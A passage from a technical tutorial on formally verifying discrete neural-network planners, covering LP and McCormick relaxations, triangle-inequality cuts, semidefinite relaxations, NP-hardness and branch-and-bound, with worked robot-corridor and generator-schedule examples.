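w ≥ 0, w ≥ a₁ + a₂ − 1, w ≤ a₁, w ≤ a₂.

Each inequality comes from multiplying two nonnegative quantities. For instance, expanding (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ≥ 0 gives the second. If either decision is 0 or 1, the inequalities force w to equal the product, so they are loose only when both decisions are fractional.

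The corridor shows the two kinds of relaxation working together. The violation is the product of the two decisions, so w ≤ a_A and w ≤ a_B. With constants of −0.03, intervals show that neither score can fall below −15.03. The threshold's big-M inequality then becomes a ≤ 1 + score/15.03 for each robot. Adding the two and using the limit of −0.06 on the sum of the scores gives

a_A + a_B ≤ 2 − 0.06/15.03 ≈ 1.996.

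So w is at most 0.998. Since the violation must be a whole number, V* = 0, and the LP certifies the planner without splitting the region. However, a solver error of 0.002 would be enough to invalidate the certificate. Maximising the smaller of the two scores under the same inequalities gives −0.03, which is easier to trust.

The LP relaxation does worse on Example B, where the violation adds a₁ + a₂ − 2w₁₂ for the first pair of robots and the matching expressions for the other two pairs. The LP sets every decision to one half and every w to 0, so each pair counts as one full disagreement and the bound is 3 instead of 2. Including the planner doesn't help over the region from −1 to 1, because at x = 0 its threshold inequalities allow all three decisions to be one half. Over the region from 0.3 to 1, interval propagation shows that every score is positive, which fixes every decision at 1 and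 lowers the bound to the correct value of 0.

Clauses have a similar weakness. The generator's three-hour rule needs one violation variable for each possible start, so a nine-hour schedule has six, b₂ to b₇. If the LP sets the generator to one half in every hour, the linear limits on each b equal one half, and the total can reach 3. A real schedule can break at most two of these clauses. For example, if a start in hour 2 breaks its clause, the generator is on in hour 2 and off in hour 4, so the next start that breaks a clause can't come before hour 5.

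### Valid inequalities

A valid inequality, or cut, is a constraint that every real plan satisfies but some fractional solutions do not. Adding it to the LP removes those fractional solutions without excluding any real plan, so the bound stays sound and may become tighter.

In Example B, three robots have only two directions to choose from, so at least two of them must agree. If d₁₂ stands for a₁ + a₂ − 2w₁₂, the disagreement between robots 1 and 2, then

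d₁₂ + d₁₃ + d₂₃ ≤ 2.

The all-halves solution has a total of 3 and breaks this inequality. With it, the LP's bound is 2, which is exact. The inequality belongs to a group of four for each triple. The other three have the form d₁₂ ≤ d₁₃ + d₂₃, because if robots 1 and 2 disagree, robot 3 must disagree with one of them. Distances between points obey the same rule, so all four are called triangle inequalities. (They have nothing to do with the triangle around a ReLU.)

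In Example B, the cut doesn't change any decision, since v can only be 0 or 2 and a bound of 3 already rounds down to 2. The cut helps when there are more robots. Seven robots on the loop form 21 pairs, and the McCormick bound is 21. Adding the triangle inequalities lowers it to 14. The true maximum is 12, reached when three robots go one way and four go the other.

In the generator schedule, offending starts must be at least three hours apart, so b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≤ 1 and b₅ + b₆ + b₇ ≤ 1. Adding these two cuts reduces the bound from 3 to 2, which is again the exact answer.

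Including every cut from the start is rarely practical. If every pair among the 3,672 on/off decisions in the power schedule of Za'ter and colleagues had a product variable, there would be about 33 billion triangle inequalities. Solvers therefore use the cutting-plane method, in which they solve the LP, look for cuts that the solution violates, add those cuts and solve again.

### Several neurons at once

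The network side has its own version of a cut. In Example A, each sum lies between −2 and 2, so the triangle relaxation draws its lines as if z₁ and z₂ could be anywhere in a square. They can't both be 2, because that would require x₁ = 2. The pairs that do occur satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, a diamond with half the area of the square. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, it follows that

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1.

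The two separate upper lines gave x₁ + 2. The joint inequality lowers the bound on t from 3 to 2, so it certifies the planner with a threshold of 2.5, where the triangle LP failed.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "geometric loss" for the error from enclosing the units' possible values in a larger, simpler shape. This error can grow quickly with the number of units. If the possible values of n units form a ball, the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 units.

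Joint inequalities avoid the limit on how tight relaxations of single neurons can be, but generating them for every unit takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them only for a small set of units. They choose these units with the rules that branch-and-bound solvers use to pick a unit to split, since those rules are already designed to find units where the ordinary relaxation is poor. With this method added, the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries with a 17% shorter running time. The queries tested whether fully connected MNIST classifiers kept the same answer under small changes to an image.

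Another way to tighten the LP is to divide the input region and solve a separate LP on each part. Cutting Example A in half at x₁ = 0 lowers its bound from 3 to 2.67, which is still too high for a threshold of 2.5. Cutting along the lines where z₁ and z₂ change sign makes four parts in which every ReLU is decided, so the bound is exact. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proves that a suitable finite partition always removes the LP's error. It also proves that finding the best division into two parts is NP-hard, so the paper's method minimises a worst-case estimate of the error instead. The experiments included small classifiers of iris flowers.

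### Cost and reach

The strongest current general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, is based on linear bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that it won the 2026 competition using backward bound propagation, optimised slopes, cutting planes, and branch and bound. It ran on a rented machine that had one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours.

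In the competition, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which are planners with a few discrete actions, have five inputs and 13,000 parameters, while the largest image classifier has 138 million parameters. The classifier's problems allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof is.

Several of the competition's benchmarks include transformers, the type of network that Za'ter and colleagues use for scheduling. Bound propagation can handle transformers in principle, because it needs only a linear relaxation of each operation, and McCormick inequalities can relax the products in attention layers. But the two networks in the benchmark for transformer image classifiers have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its designers shrank them because transformers are hard to verify.

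Chiu and colleagues say that LP-based bound propagation scales to millions of neurons. They add that it usually becomes less effective as the input region grows, because more units are undecided and their triangles get larger. This matters for planners because an operator may want a guarantee over every demand forecast for a winter's day, whereas an image benchmark typically allows only tiny changes to one picture.

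Random sampling can shrink the triangles, but the resulting bounds may not hold for every input. Marzari and colleagues, in the paper with the two-layer network above, estimate the range of each hidden unit from randomly drawn inputs and build the linear bounds on those estimates. On MNIST and CIFAR image classifiers, this supported claims, with at least 99% confidence, about input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could certify. This suggests that loose limits on hidden units cause much of the error in ordinary linear bounds. However, a rare input can push a unit outside its estimated range, so the method does not certify that V* is below the stated number.

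None of these experiments tested a planner whose rules link hundreds of on/off decisions. The McCormick inequalities and the cuts remain sound for such a planner, since their proofs don't depend on where the decisions come from. Experiments have yet to show how tight they would be when combined with a large trained network.

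## Semidefinite relaxations

The linear relaxations gave each product, such as a₁a₂, its own variable. A semidefinite program (SDP) puts all the products into one matrix and requires them to be consistent with one another. The bound is often tighter but takes much longer to compute.

### From products to a matrix

Write the two decisions in the corridor as a vector with a leading 1, r = (1, a₁, a₂). Multiplying every entry by every entry gives the matrix M = rrᵀ:

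| | 1 | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | a₁ | a₂ |
| **a₁** | a₁ | a₁² | a₁a₂ |
| **a₂** | a₂ | a₁a₂ | a₂² |

The violation a₁a₂ is now a single entry of M. Any quadratic function of the decisions is a weighted sum of M's entries, so it is linear in M. This step is called lifting.

A symmetric matrix comes from a vector r exactly when its top-left entry is 1, it is positive semidefinite, and it has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first.

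A matrix is positive semidefinite if it has no negative eigenvalues, which can also be stated in terms of squares. For any numbers c₀, c₁ and c₂, the square (c₀ + c₁a₁ + c₂a₂)² can't be negative. Expanding it gives a weighted sum of the entries of M. M is positive semidefinite if this sum is at least 0 for every choice of c₀, c₁ and c₂.

The rank-one condition makes the problem hard, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. The relaxation drops this condition and keeps the others. Every plan's matrix still satisfies the remaining conditions, so the SDP's maximum is an upper bound. Averages of these matrices also satisfy them, so M can be read as a table of averages over a random mix of plans, which is why it is also called a moment matrix. The gap between the bound and the true maximum comes from matrices that satisfy the remaining conditions but that no mix of plans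 could produce.

For 0/1 decisions, the equation a² = a makes the diagonal of M equal to its first row. For decisions of +1 and −1, s² = 1 makes every diagonal entry 1.

At the three-robot junction, where no two robots may enter together, the rules set a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ to 0. Choosing the square (1 − a₁ − a₂ − a₃)² and using a² = a then gives

1 − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ ≥ 0,

so at most one robot enters. The LP gave 1.5. The rules have to enter as products, though. If the SDP contains only the inequalities a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 and so on, it can set every decision to ½ and every product to ¼, and its bound is also 1.5.

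An SDP doesn't automatically include the McCormick inequalities. With a₁ = a₂ = ¼, it allows w, the variable that stands for the product a₁a₂, to be as low as −⅛, although neither decision is negative. Adding the McCormick inequalities, which include w ≥ 0, rules this out.

### Example B: directions as arrows

Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between some set of vectors. In Example B, three robots on a loop each have a direction sᵢ of +1 or −1. The SDP replaces each direction with a vector of length 1, which may point anywhere, and replaces s₁s₂ with the dot product of the two corresponding vectors. If all the vectors lie on one line, each one again represents +1 or −1.

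Let S = s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃, so that the violation is v = (3 − S)/2. The squared length of s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is 3 + 2S, which can't be negative. So S is at least −1.5, and v is at most 2.25.

Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, reach this bound. Each dot product is −½, so each pair counts as (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75 of a disagreement, and the total is 2.25. The violation is a whole number, so the bound rounds down to 2, the exact worst case.

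Before rounding, this bound is slightly looser than the one from the LP with triangle inequalities. With seven robots, the SDP bound is tighter. The same argument gives S ≥ −3.5 over the 21 pairs, so the SDP bound is (21 + 3.5)/2 = 12.25, and seven arrows spaced evenly around a circle attain it. It rounds down to the true maximum of 12, while the LP with triangle inequalities gives 14.

These SDPs leave out the network, so over the region from 0.3 to 1 they still need interval propagation to fix the directions first, as the LP did.

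### ReLU units and Example A

Raghunathan and colleagues extended this approach to networks of any depth in 2018. They replaced each ReLU, y = max(z, 0), with three conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition requires y to be either 0 or z, and the first two select the larger. This encoding is exact. The SDP then replaces y² and yz with matrix entries and drops the rank-one condition. The limits on a unit's input, l ≤ z ≤ u, are also equivalent to a quadratic constraint, z² ≤ (l + u)z − lu.

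Example A has the score t = y₁ + y₂, where y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. In the SDP, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are arrows, and a unit arrow e stands for the constant 1. The input limits say that x₁ and x₂ have length at most 1. The ReLU conditions say that

|y₁|² = y₁·(x₁ + x₂)
|y₂|² = y₂·(x₁ − x₂).

Adding them and collecting terms gives

|y₁|² + |y₂|² = x₁·(y₁ + y₂) + x₂·(y₁ − y₂).

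Let p be the length of y₁ + y₂ and q the length of y₁ − y₂. The left side equals (p² + q²)/2, and the right side is at most p + q. Therefore

(p² + q²)/2 ≤ p + q, or equivalently (p − 1)² + (q − 1)² ≤ 2.

So p is at most 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414. The score is the dot product of e with y₁ + y₂, which is at most p, so the score has the same bound.

To see that the SDP reaches this value, let f be a unit arrow perpendicular to e, and set

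x₁ = e, x₂ = f, y₁ = (pe + f)/2, y₂ = (pe − f)/2, with p = 1 + √2.

Then y₁·(y₁ − x₁ − x₂) = (p² − 2p − 1)/4 = 0, and the second ReLU condition holds by the same calculation. Each y has a dot product of about 1.207 with e. This meets the two linear conditions because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have a dot product of 1 with e.

In this solution x₁ is 1, and x₂ has mean 0 and mean square 1, as if it were −1 or 1 with equal probability. The planner scores 2 at both (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the extra 0.414 in the SDP bound of 2.414 is relaxation error. The bound is still below 2.5, so the SDP certifies the planner at that threshold, which the triangle LP could not do.

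| Problem | plain LP | LP with added cuts | SDP | exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| junction, three robots | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Example A | 3 | 2 | 2.414 | 2 |
| Example B | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Example B with seven robots | 21 | 14 | 12.25 | 12 |

The LP's exact result on Example A depended on an inequality derived by hand for those two units. The SDP achieves most of the same tightening without that inequality.

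Extra constraints can tighten the SDP too. Since y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ and x₂ ≥ −1, the product (y₁ − x₁ − x₂)(1 + x₂) is never negative for the real planner, but it is about −0.29 in the solution above. Requiring this product and the matching one for y₂ to be nonnegative lowers the bound to √10 − 1 ≈ 2.16.

Raghunathan and colleagues show that the LP is tighter than the SDP for a single ReLU. For example, if z lies between −1 and 2, the LP's triangle allows y to be at most 0.667 at z = 0, while the SDP allows up to 0.707. Later SDP methods therefore often add the triangle's upper line.

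On a digit classifier trained to suit the LP, the LP failed to certify 22% of the test images and the SDP failed on 20%. On two other digit classifiers, the LP failed on 97% and 100%, while the SDP failed on 20% and 18%. Each SDP took about 25 minutes, five times as long as the LP. Without the quadratic limits on the hidden units, the SDP failed on more than 90% of images.

### The dual solution as a certificate

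The arrows show that the SDP's maximum is at least 2.25 or 2.414. A certificate has to show that no plan exceeds the bound, and it comes from the dual problem, as it does for an LP. For Example B, the dual solution amounts to one identity:

2.25 − v = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)²/4.

A checker can verify the identity by expanding the right side and replacing each sᵢ² with 1. A square is never negative, so v is at most 2.25. The checker doesn't need to trust the solver or know how it found the identity.

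Example A needs more terms. For every input and the ReLU outputs it produces,

1 + √2 − t = (2 + √2)/4 · (1 − x₁²) + √2/4 · (1 − x₂²) + (1 − x₁)²/2 + √2/4 · (y₁ − y₂ − x₂)² + √2/4 · (y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − √2)².

The first two terms are at least 0 because the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the other three are at least 0 because they are squares. For example, the input (1, 1) gives y₁ = 2, y₂ = 0 and t = 2. The left side is then about 0.414, and the right side is 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.354 + 0.061, which agrees after rounding.

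In general, the dual solution supplies a multiplier for each constraint and a positive semidefinite matrix whose quadratic form is a sum of squares. Any multipliers that leave a sum of squares prove a sound bound, even if they are not optimal. In practice, the solver computes these values approximately, so a rigorous check must also account for small numerical errors.

### Higher orders

If the bound is too loose, the matrix can be made larger. The Lasserre hierarchy is a sequence of SDPs in which the matrix of order d has a row for every product of up to d variables. The SDPs so far are of order one. At order two, the vector for Example B becomes

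(1, s₁, s₂, s₃, s₁s₂, s₁s₃, s₂s₃).

New squares are now available. In particular, (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃) = s₂s₃ because s₁² = 1, and this leads to

2 − v = (1 + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃)²/8.

The order-two bound is therefore 2, which is exact, even without adding a triangle inequality. The order-two relaxation also has entries for products of three or four decisions, so it can represent the generator's three-hour rule, whose violation is (1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₄), without an auxiliary variable.

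*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) cites theorems that the bounds approach the exact value as the order grows, and that for most problems they reach it at some finite order. The obstacle is the size of the matrix. For the 3,672 on/off decisions in the power schedule of Za'ter and colleagues, the matrix has 3,673 rows at order one and about 6.7 million at order two, before counting the network's variables.

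Sparse polynomial optimisation replaces the relaxation's single large matrix with smaller ones that must agree where they overlap. This is possible because a hidden unit depends directly only on the layer before it, so most products of distant units never appear in a constraint. For a network with two hidden layers, Yang and colleagues make one group of variables for each input and one for each second-layer unit, and each group also contains the whole first hidden layer. At order one, splitting the matrix this way doesn't loosen the bound.

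### Networks with yes-or-no hidden units

Yang and colleagues study binarised networks, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and every hidden unit outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of its input. Each hidden unit therefore makes the same kind of decision as the final threshold of a discrete planner. With score t and decision s, the encoding is

s² = 1, st ≥ 0.

The order-one SDP built on these conditions can be worse than the LP. Yang and colleagues prove that for every such network with at least two hidden layers, there is some linear objective on which it is. Their remedy is to replace st ≥ 0 with four products of quantities that are never negative. If t lies between lo and hi, with 0 in between, they are

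(1 + s)t ≥ 0
(1 − s)(−t) ≥ 0
(1 + s)(hi − t) ≥ 0
(1 − s)(t − lo) ≥ 0.

The last two constraints are redundant when s is exactly +1 or −1, because the limits on t already imply them, but they matter once the rank-one condition is dropped. For example, adding the second and third cancels the product st and leaves 2t ≤ hi(1 + s). Since a = (1 + s)/2, this is t ≤ hi·a, one of the big-M inequalities from the exact encoding. The SDP now implies every constraint in the corresponding LP, so its bound can't be worse.

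Tightening the SDP improves the bound substantially on densely connected networks. On a random network with 300 inputs and two layers of 100 units, the LP gave a lower bound on the output of −78.8, the plain SDP −78.6 and the tightened SDP −24.7 (higher is better). With 500 inputs, the plain SDP gave the worst bound of the three. On networks with few connections, the improvement was often small, for example from −999.8 to −943.7.

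They then tested trained digit classifiers on 100 images, giving an exact mixed-integer solver up to 600 seconds per image. For the network with fewer connections, the number of images proved robust was as follows.

| Change allowed per pixel (grey levels out of 255) | LP | SDP | exact solver | average time, SDP | average time, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
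| 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 10.8 s | 252 s |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38.3 s | 428 s |

The exact solver proved more images robust at every size of change, and it found counterexamples for others, which a relaxation can't do. It was also faster for small changes, but the SDP's running time grew much more slowly. At 1.5 grey levels, the SDP certified one image in 71 seconds that the exact solver could not settle in 600.

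When the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each pixel, the SDP did better. At the largest radius on the same network, it certified 13 images in an average of 34 seconds, while the exact solver certified 6 in an average of 556 seconds. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing LP bounds with SDP bounds inside branch and bound, but have not yet tried this.

This is probably the closest published evidence for planners with many binary outputs, since both problems are hard because they involve a large set of linked binary choices. But the binary choices here are hidden units, and the property tested is a comparison of two scores rather than a count of violated constraints.

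### The cost of solving

The standard solvers use interior-point methods, which keep M strictly inside the set of positive semidefinite matrices while moving toward the optimum. Each step requires solving a large system of equations involving the whole matrix. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of hidden units, so doubling that number multiplies the time by about eight.

First-order methods avoid these systems by taking gradient steps on the dual. In Example B, the violation is v = 1.5 + sᵀQs, where Q has 0 on the diagonal and −¼ everywhere else. The largest eigenvalue of Q is ¼, and s has squared length 3, so sᵀQs is at most 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and v is again at most 2.25. In larger problems, the solver adjusts the multipliers to lower the largest eigenvalue, which it can find using only repeated multiplication by the matrix. Each set of multipliers gives a sound bound,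 so the solver can stop early.

Low-rank methods write M as VVᵀ, where V has few columns, and optimise V directly. M is then automatically positive semidefinite. The seven arrows in the larger version of Example B fit in a plane, so V needs two columns. Optimising over V is not a convex problem, though, and the value found cannot be taken as an upper bound until a dual solution confirms it.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say in *SDP-CROWN* that even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration, SDP methods remain impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 hidden units. On a small digit classifier, a low-rank solver certified 53% of 200 images as robust, and a direct search had shown that at most 54% could be. The solver took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other eight networks in the comparison.

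### SDP bounds inside bound propagation

SDP-CROWN uses an SDP to tighten the linear bounds in bound propagation, without solving a large SDP for the network. It is designed for ball-shaped input regions, which limit the Euclidean norm of the change to the input. Ordinary bound propagation computes its linear bounds over the smallest box containing the ball, which is much larger than the ball when there are many units.

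SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of each upper-bounding line and replaces its constant with a smaller one, derived from the dual of an SDP for the ball. The formula for this constant has one adjustable number per layer, λ, whereas a full SDP for a layer of n units would need about n² numbers. Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the gradient steps that tune the slopes in α-CROWN can also tune λ.

If the ball is centred at 0 with radius ρ, and the upper lines for the units have slopes g₁, g₂ and so on, the ordinary constant is ρ times the sum of the slopes. The improved constant is ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares.

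In Example A, the backward pass gave

t ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2.

Because z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, the sum z₁² + z₂² equals 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4. So the pair (z₁, z₂) stays in a disc of radius 2. Both slopes are ½, and the constant falls from 2 × (½ + ½) = 2 to 2 × √(¼ + ¼) = √2. This gives t ≤ x₁ + √2, which is at most 2.414, the same as the full SDP's bound.

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on image classifiers, using 200 images for each. On the largest network, which had about 65,000 hidden units and 2.47 million parameters, it certified 63.5% of the images in an average of 73 seconds each. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and a version with branching and cutting planes certified 6% in about 280 seconds. A direct search showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%.

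Part of that difference comes from the choice of networks. The researchers retrained all of them so that outputs change slowly with inputs, because otherwise few images would be robust to changes of this kind. On the largest network, a crude method that multiplies together one sensitivity limit per layer certified 47.5% of images in about a second. On the small digit classifier, SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%, compared with 41% for bound propagation with cutting planes and 53% for the low-rank SDP.

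The shape of the input region also matters for planners. A limit on the combined error of a robot's sensors might define a ball, but a demand forecast with a separate range for each hour defines a box. Bound propagation already handles boxes well at the input layer, so the published gains may not carry over to them.

### One SDP for all the alternatives

To prove that a planner always selects "left", an SDP method usually solves one SDP for each alternative action. This takes a lot of computation when there are many actions. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) combines all the alternatives in a single SDP.

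They work with classifiers, where the alternatives are the wrong classes. Each wrong class j gets a 0/1 variable βⱼ, exactly one of which equals 1. If t₀ is the score of the correct class, the problem is to minimise

t₀ − (β₁t₁ + β₂t₂ + …).

The minimum is attained at the most dangerous wrong class, so if a lower bound on it is above 0, no wrong class can outscore the correct one. The products βⱼtⱼ are linear combinations of entries in the lifted matrix. For the β variables, the condition β² = β makes the diagonal entries equal the corresponding entries in the first row, and βᵢβⱼ = 0 whenever i and j differ. McCormick inequalities tighten the relaxation of the products of β and the scores.

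The method also keeps the SDP manageable by splitting the matrix into one block for each pair of consecutive layers and removing every hidden unit whose input has a fixed sign over the whole region. A unit that is always off contributes nothing, and one that is always on is a linear function of earlier layers. Substituting that function creates products between distant layers. The blocks don't contain these products, so the method replaces them with linear bounds, which makes the relaxation somewhat looser.

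Boyer and colleagues compared the single SDP with two methods that solve one SDP per class. The stronger method includes 10% of the possible product constraints, and the faster one includes none.

| Network | single SDP | per class, with product constraints | per class, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 100 units per layer | 25 of 96 images, 98 min | 41 of 96, 62 min | 41 of 96, 9 min |
| 10 classes, 200 units per layer | 71 of 100 images, 84 min | 56 of 100, 203 min | 56 of 100, 15 min |
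| 100 classes | 121 of 139 images, 35 min | 26 hours for one image | 20 hours for one image |

The times are averages per image, except for the two based on a single image. With 10 classes, the single SDP was slower than the faster per-class method on both networks, and it certified fewer images on the smaller one. It did better with 200 units per layer partly because of the product constraints, as solving only one SDP left time to include 60% of them. The single SDP helped most clearly with 100 classes, although that network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly, and the test allowed only very small changes to the images.

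A planner with a handful of actions therefore gains little from merging the problems, but a scheduler has to merge them. In its merged problem, the on/off decisions replace the β variables, and the violation function replaces the difference in scores. Pairwise rules can be included directly, since their violations are already entries of M. The experiments of Boyer and colleagues go up to 100 alternatives, of which exactly one is selected. This structure is much simpler than a schedule's, where thousands of decisions can each be on or off.

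## Exact methods for a single decision

All the relaxations described so far can return a bound above V*. Exact methods remove the gap by splitting the problem into cases until the relaxation of each case is tight enough. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the planner, and complexity theory suggests that no method can always avoid this growth.

### Why the problem is hard

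The yes-or-no version of the problem is to decide whether some input within given linear limits makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets given linear conditions. For a planner, the output conditions describe an unsafe choice, so the answer is yes exactly when a violation exists. Katz, Barrett and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof.

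One half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. The proof turns the formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c, and the clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

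This is 0 when a = b = 0 and c = 1, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 1 for the other seven assignments. The network adds up the outputs for all the clauses, so a formula with 20 clauses has a solution exactly when the sum can reach 20.

The inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values such as 0.5. Two more ReLU units per input are enough, because ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ only if x is 0 or 1. The 2017 proof was flawed at this step because some real-valued inputs could pass its test without matching any assignment that satisfies the formula.

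A method that always finds violations quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody has managed despite decades of work. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

The other half of the proof shows that every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a violating input if there is one. The violating input itself is the more obvious evidence, but the 2017 proof did not show that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits.

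This argument also gives an algorithm that solves at most 2ᵏ linear programs for a planner with k undecided ReLU units, so the problem is easy when k is small, however many inputs the planner has. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) concludes that the number of ReLU units makes the problem hard, and that fast exact methods are unlikely to exist for any useful class of networks.

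NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, and a particular planner may be much easier to verify. The difficulty depends mostly on how many units remain undecided over the input region. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which a program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing the same function. The winning tool solved 78% of the problems in this benchmark, and no other tool solved more than 35%.

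Hardness also can make safety more difficult to prove than a violation. A single input is enough to prove a violation, and anyone can check it by running it through the planner. No known form of evidence for safety is always short, so a proof that no violation exists may have to list a very large number of cases.

### The planner as a mixed-integer program

One 0/1 variable r per undecided unit makes the triangle relaxation exact. If y = max(z, 0) and z lies between l and u, with 0 in between, the constraints are

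y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ur, y ≤ z − l(1 − r).

The constraints force y = z when r = 1 and y = 0 when r = 0. If the solver lets r take fractional values, the largest possible y is where the two upper limits on y meet, at r = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the triangle. A MILP solver therefore starts from the same bound as the triangle LP and improves it by branching on r.

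The full program for a planner also includes the 0/1 variables introduced earlier for decisions and broken rules. The solver maximises the weighted number of broken rules.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applies this encoding to networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. It minimises the "safe" score minus the "unsafe" score over all inputs within a given distance of a known safe state. If the minimum is above 0, the network classifies all of those inputs as safe. Otherwise, the network may still be right, because the grid may really be unsafe at the input that gives the minimum. The paper therefore computes the true classification of that input before counting the change in classification as an error.

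The limits l and u must be valid and should be as tight as possible. In Example A, limits of −2 and 2 give a starting bound of 3 on the score. Limits of −10 and 10 are also valid, but they give a starting bound of 11. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tighten the limits with interval arithmetic. Sälzer and Lange point out that finite limits might not exist unless every input is bounded.

A better encoding of each unit can also reduce branching. The triangle depends only on the range of the unit's weighted sum z, not on how each input contributes to it. In Example A, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) also satisfies y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1, and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) likewise satisfies y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these two bounds gives t ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without branching.

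A ReLU with n inputs can have 2ⁿ inequalities of this kind, so a solver has to generate them as needed. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) gives a fast way to find one that the current solution violates. For a ReLU, this takes little more time than sorting the inputs. The method also covers units whose output jumps between fixed levels, so it should apply to the threshold at the end of a discrete planner.

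### Example A by cases

Suppose the solver uses only the triangles. Its first LP gives a bound of 3 on the score t = y₁ + y₂. It then splits on the first unit.

If that unit is off, y₁ = 0 and t is at most 2. If it is on, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the second unit still has its triangle, so

t ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this is 3. The bound for the whole problem is the larger of the two, so it is still 3 after one split. Splitting the "on" case on the second unit finishes the problem.

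| Case | LP bound on t |
|---|---|
| no split | 3 |
| first unit off | 2 |
| first unit on | 3 |
| first on, second on | 2 |
| first on, second off | 2 |

The largest bound among the unsplit cases is now 2, and the planner reaches it at (1, 0), so the maximum is exactly 2. The solver did not have to split the "first unit off" case, because that case's bound was no higher than a score the planner reaches. Branch and bound is faster than checking every on/off pattern because it skips such cases.

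Now suppose the planner takes the unsafe action when t exceeds 2.5. The decision a satisfies t ≥ 2.5a, so the first LP allows a = 1 and the bound on the violation is 1. After the two splits, t is at most 2, so a is at most 0.8. Since a must be a whole number, it is 0, which certifies that the planner is safe.

### Stopping early

Branch and bound keeps a lower bound L as well as an upper bound U. The first LP for Example A has a solution at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 with a score of 3, but running the planner on this input gives a score of 2. So branch and bound starts with L = 2 and U = 3.

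In general, the solver raises L by running the planner on promising inputs, and lowers U by splitting the case with the highest bound. Even if we stop it after one split in Example A, we know that the maximum lies between 2 and 3. This is enough to show that the planner is unsafe if the threshold is 1.5 and safe if it is 3. When the violation is a whole number, the solver can stop as soon as U − L is less than 1.

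A good counterexample search also speeds up the rest of the computation, because the solver can discard any case whose upper bound is at most L. Most tools therefore start with random sampling or gradient steps before attempting a proof. These searches can miss violations. One benchmark in the 2025 competition has 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winning tool found all 50, the runner-up found 30, and a third tool found none.

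### Example B by enumeration

Six of the eight possible combinations of directions have two violations each, but the planner can produce only four of the eight, because its scores are always x + 0.2, x and x − 0.2.

| Input x | robot 1 | robot 2 | robot 3 | violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 or less | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | 0 |
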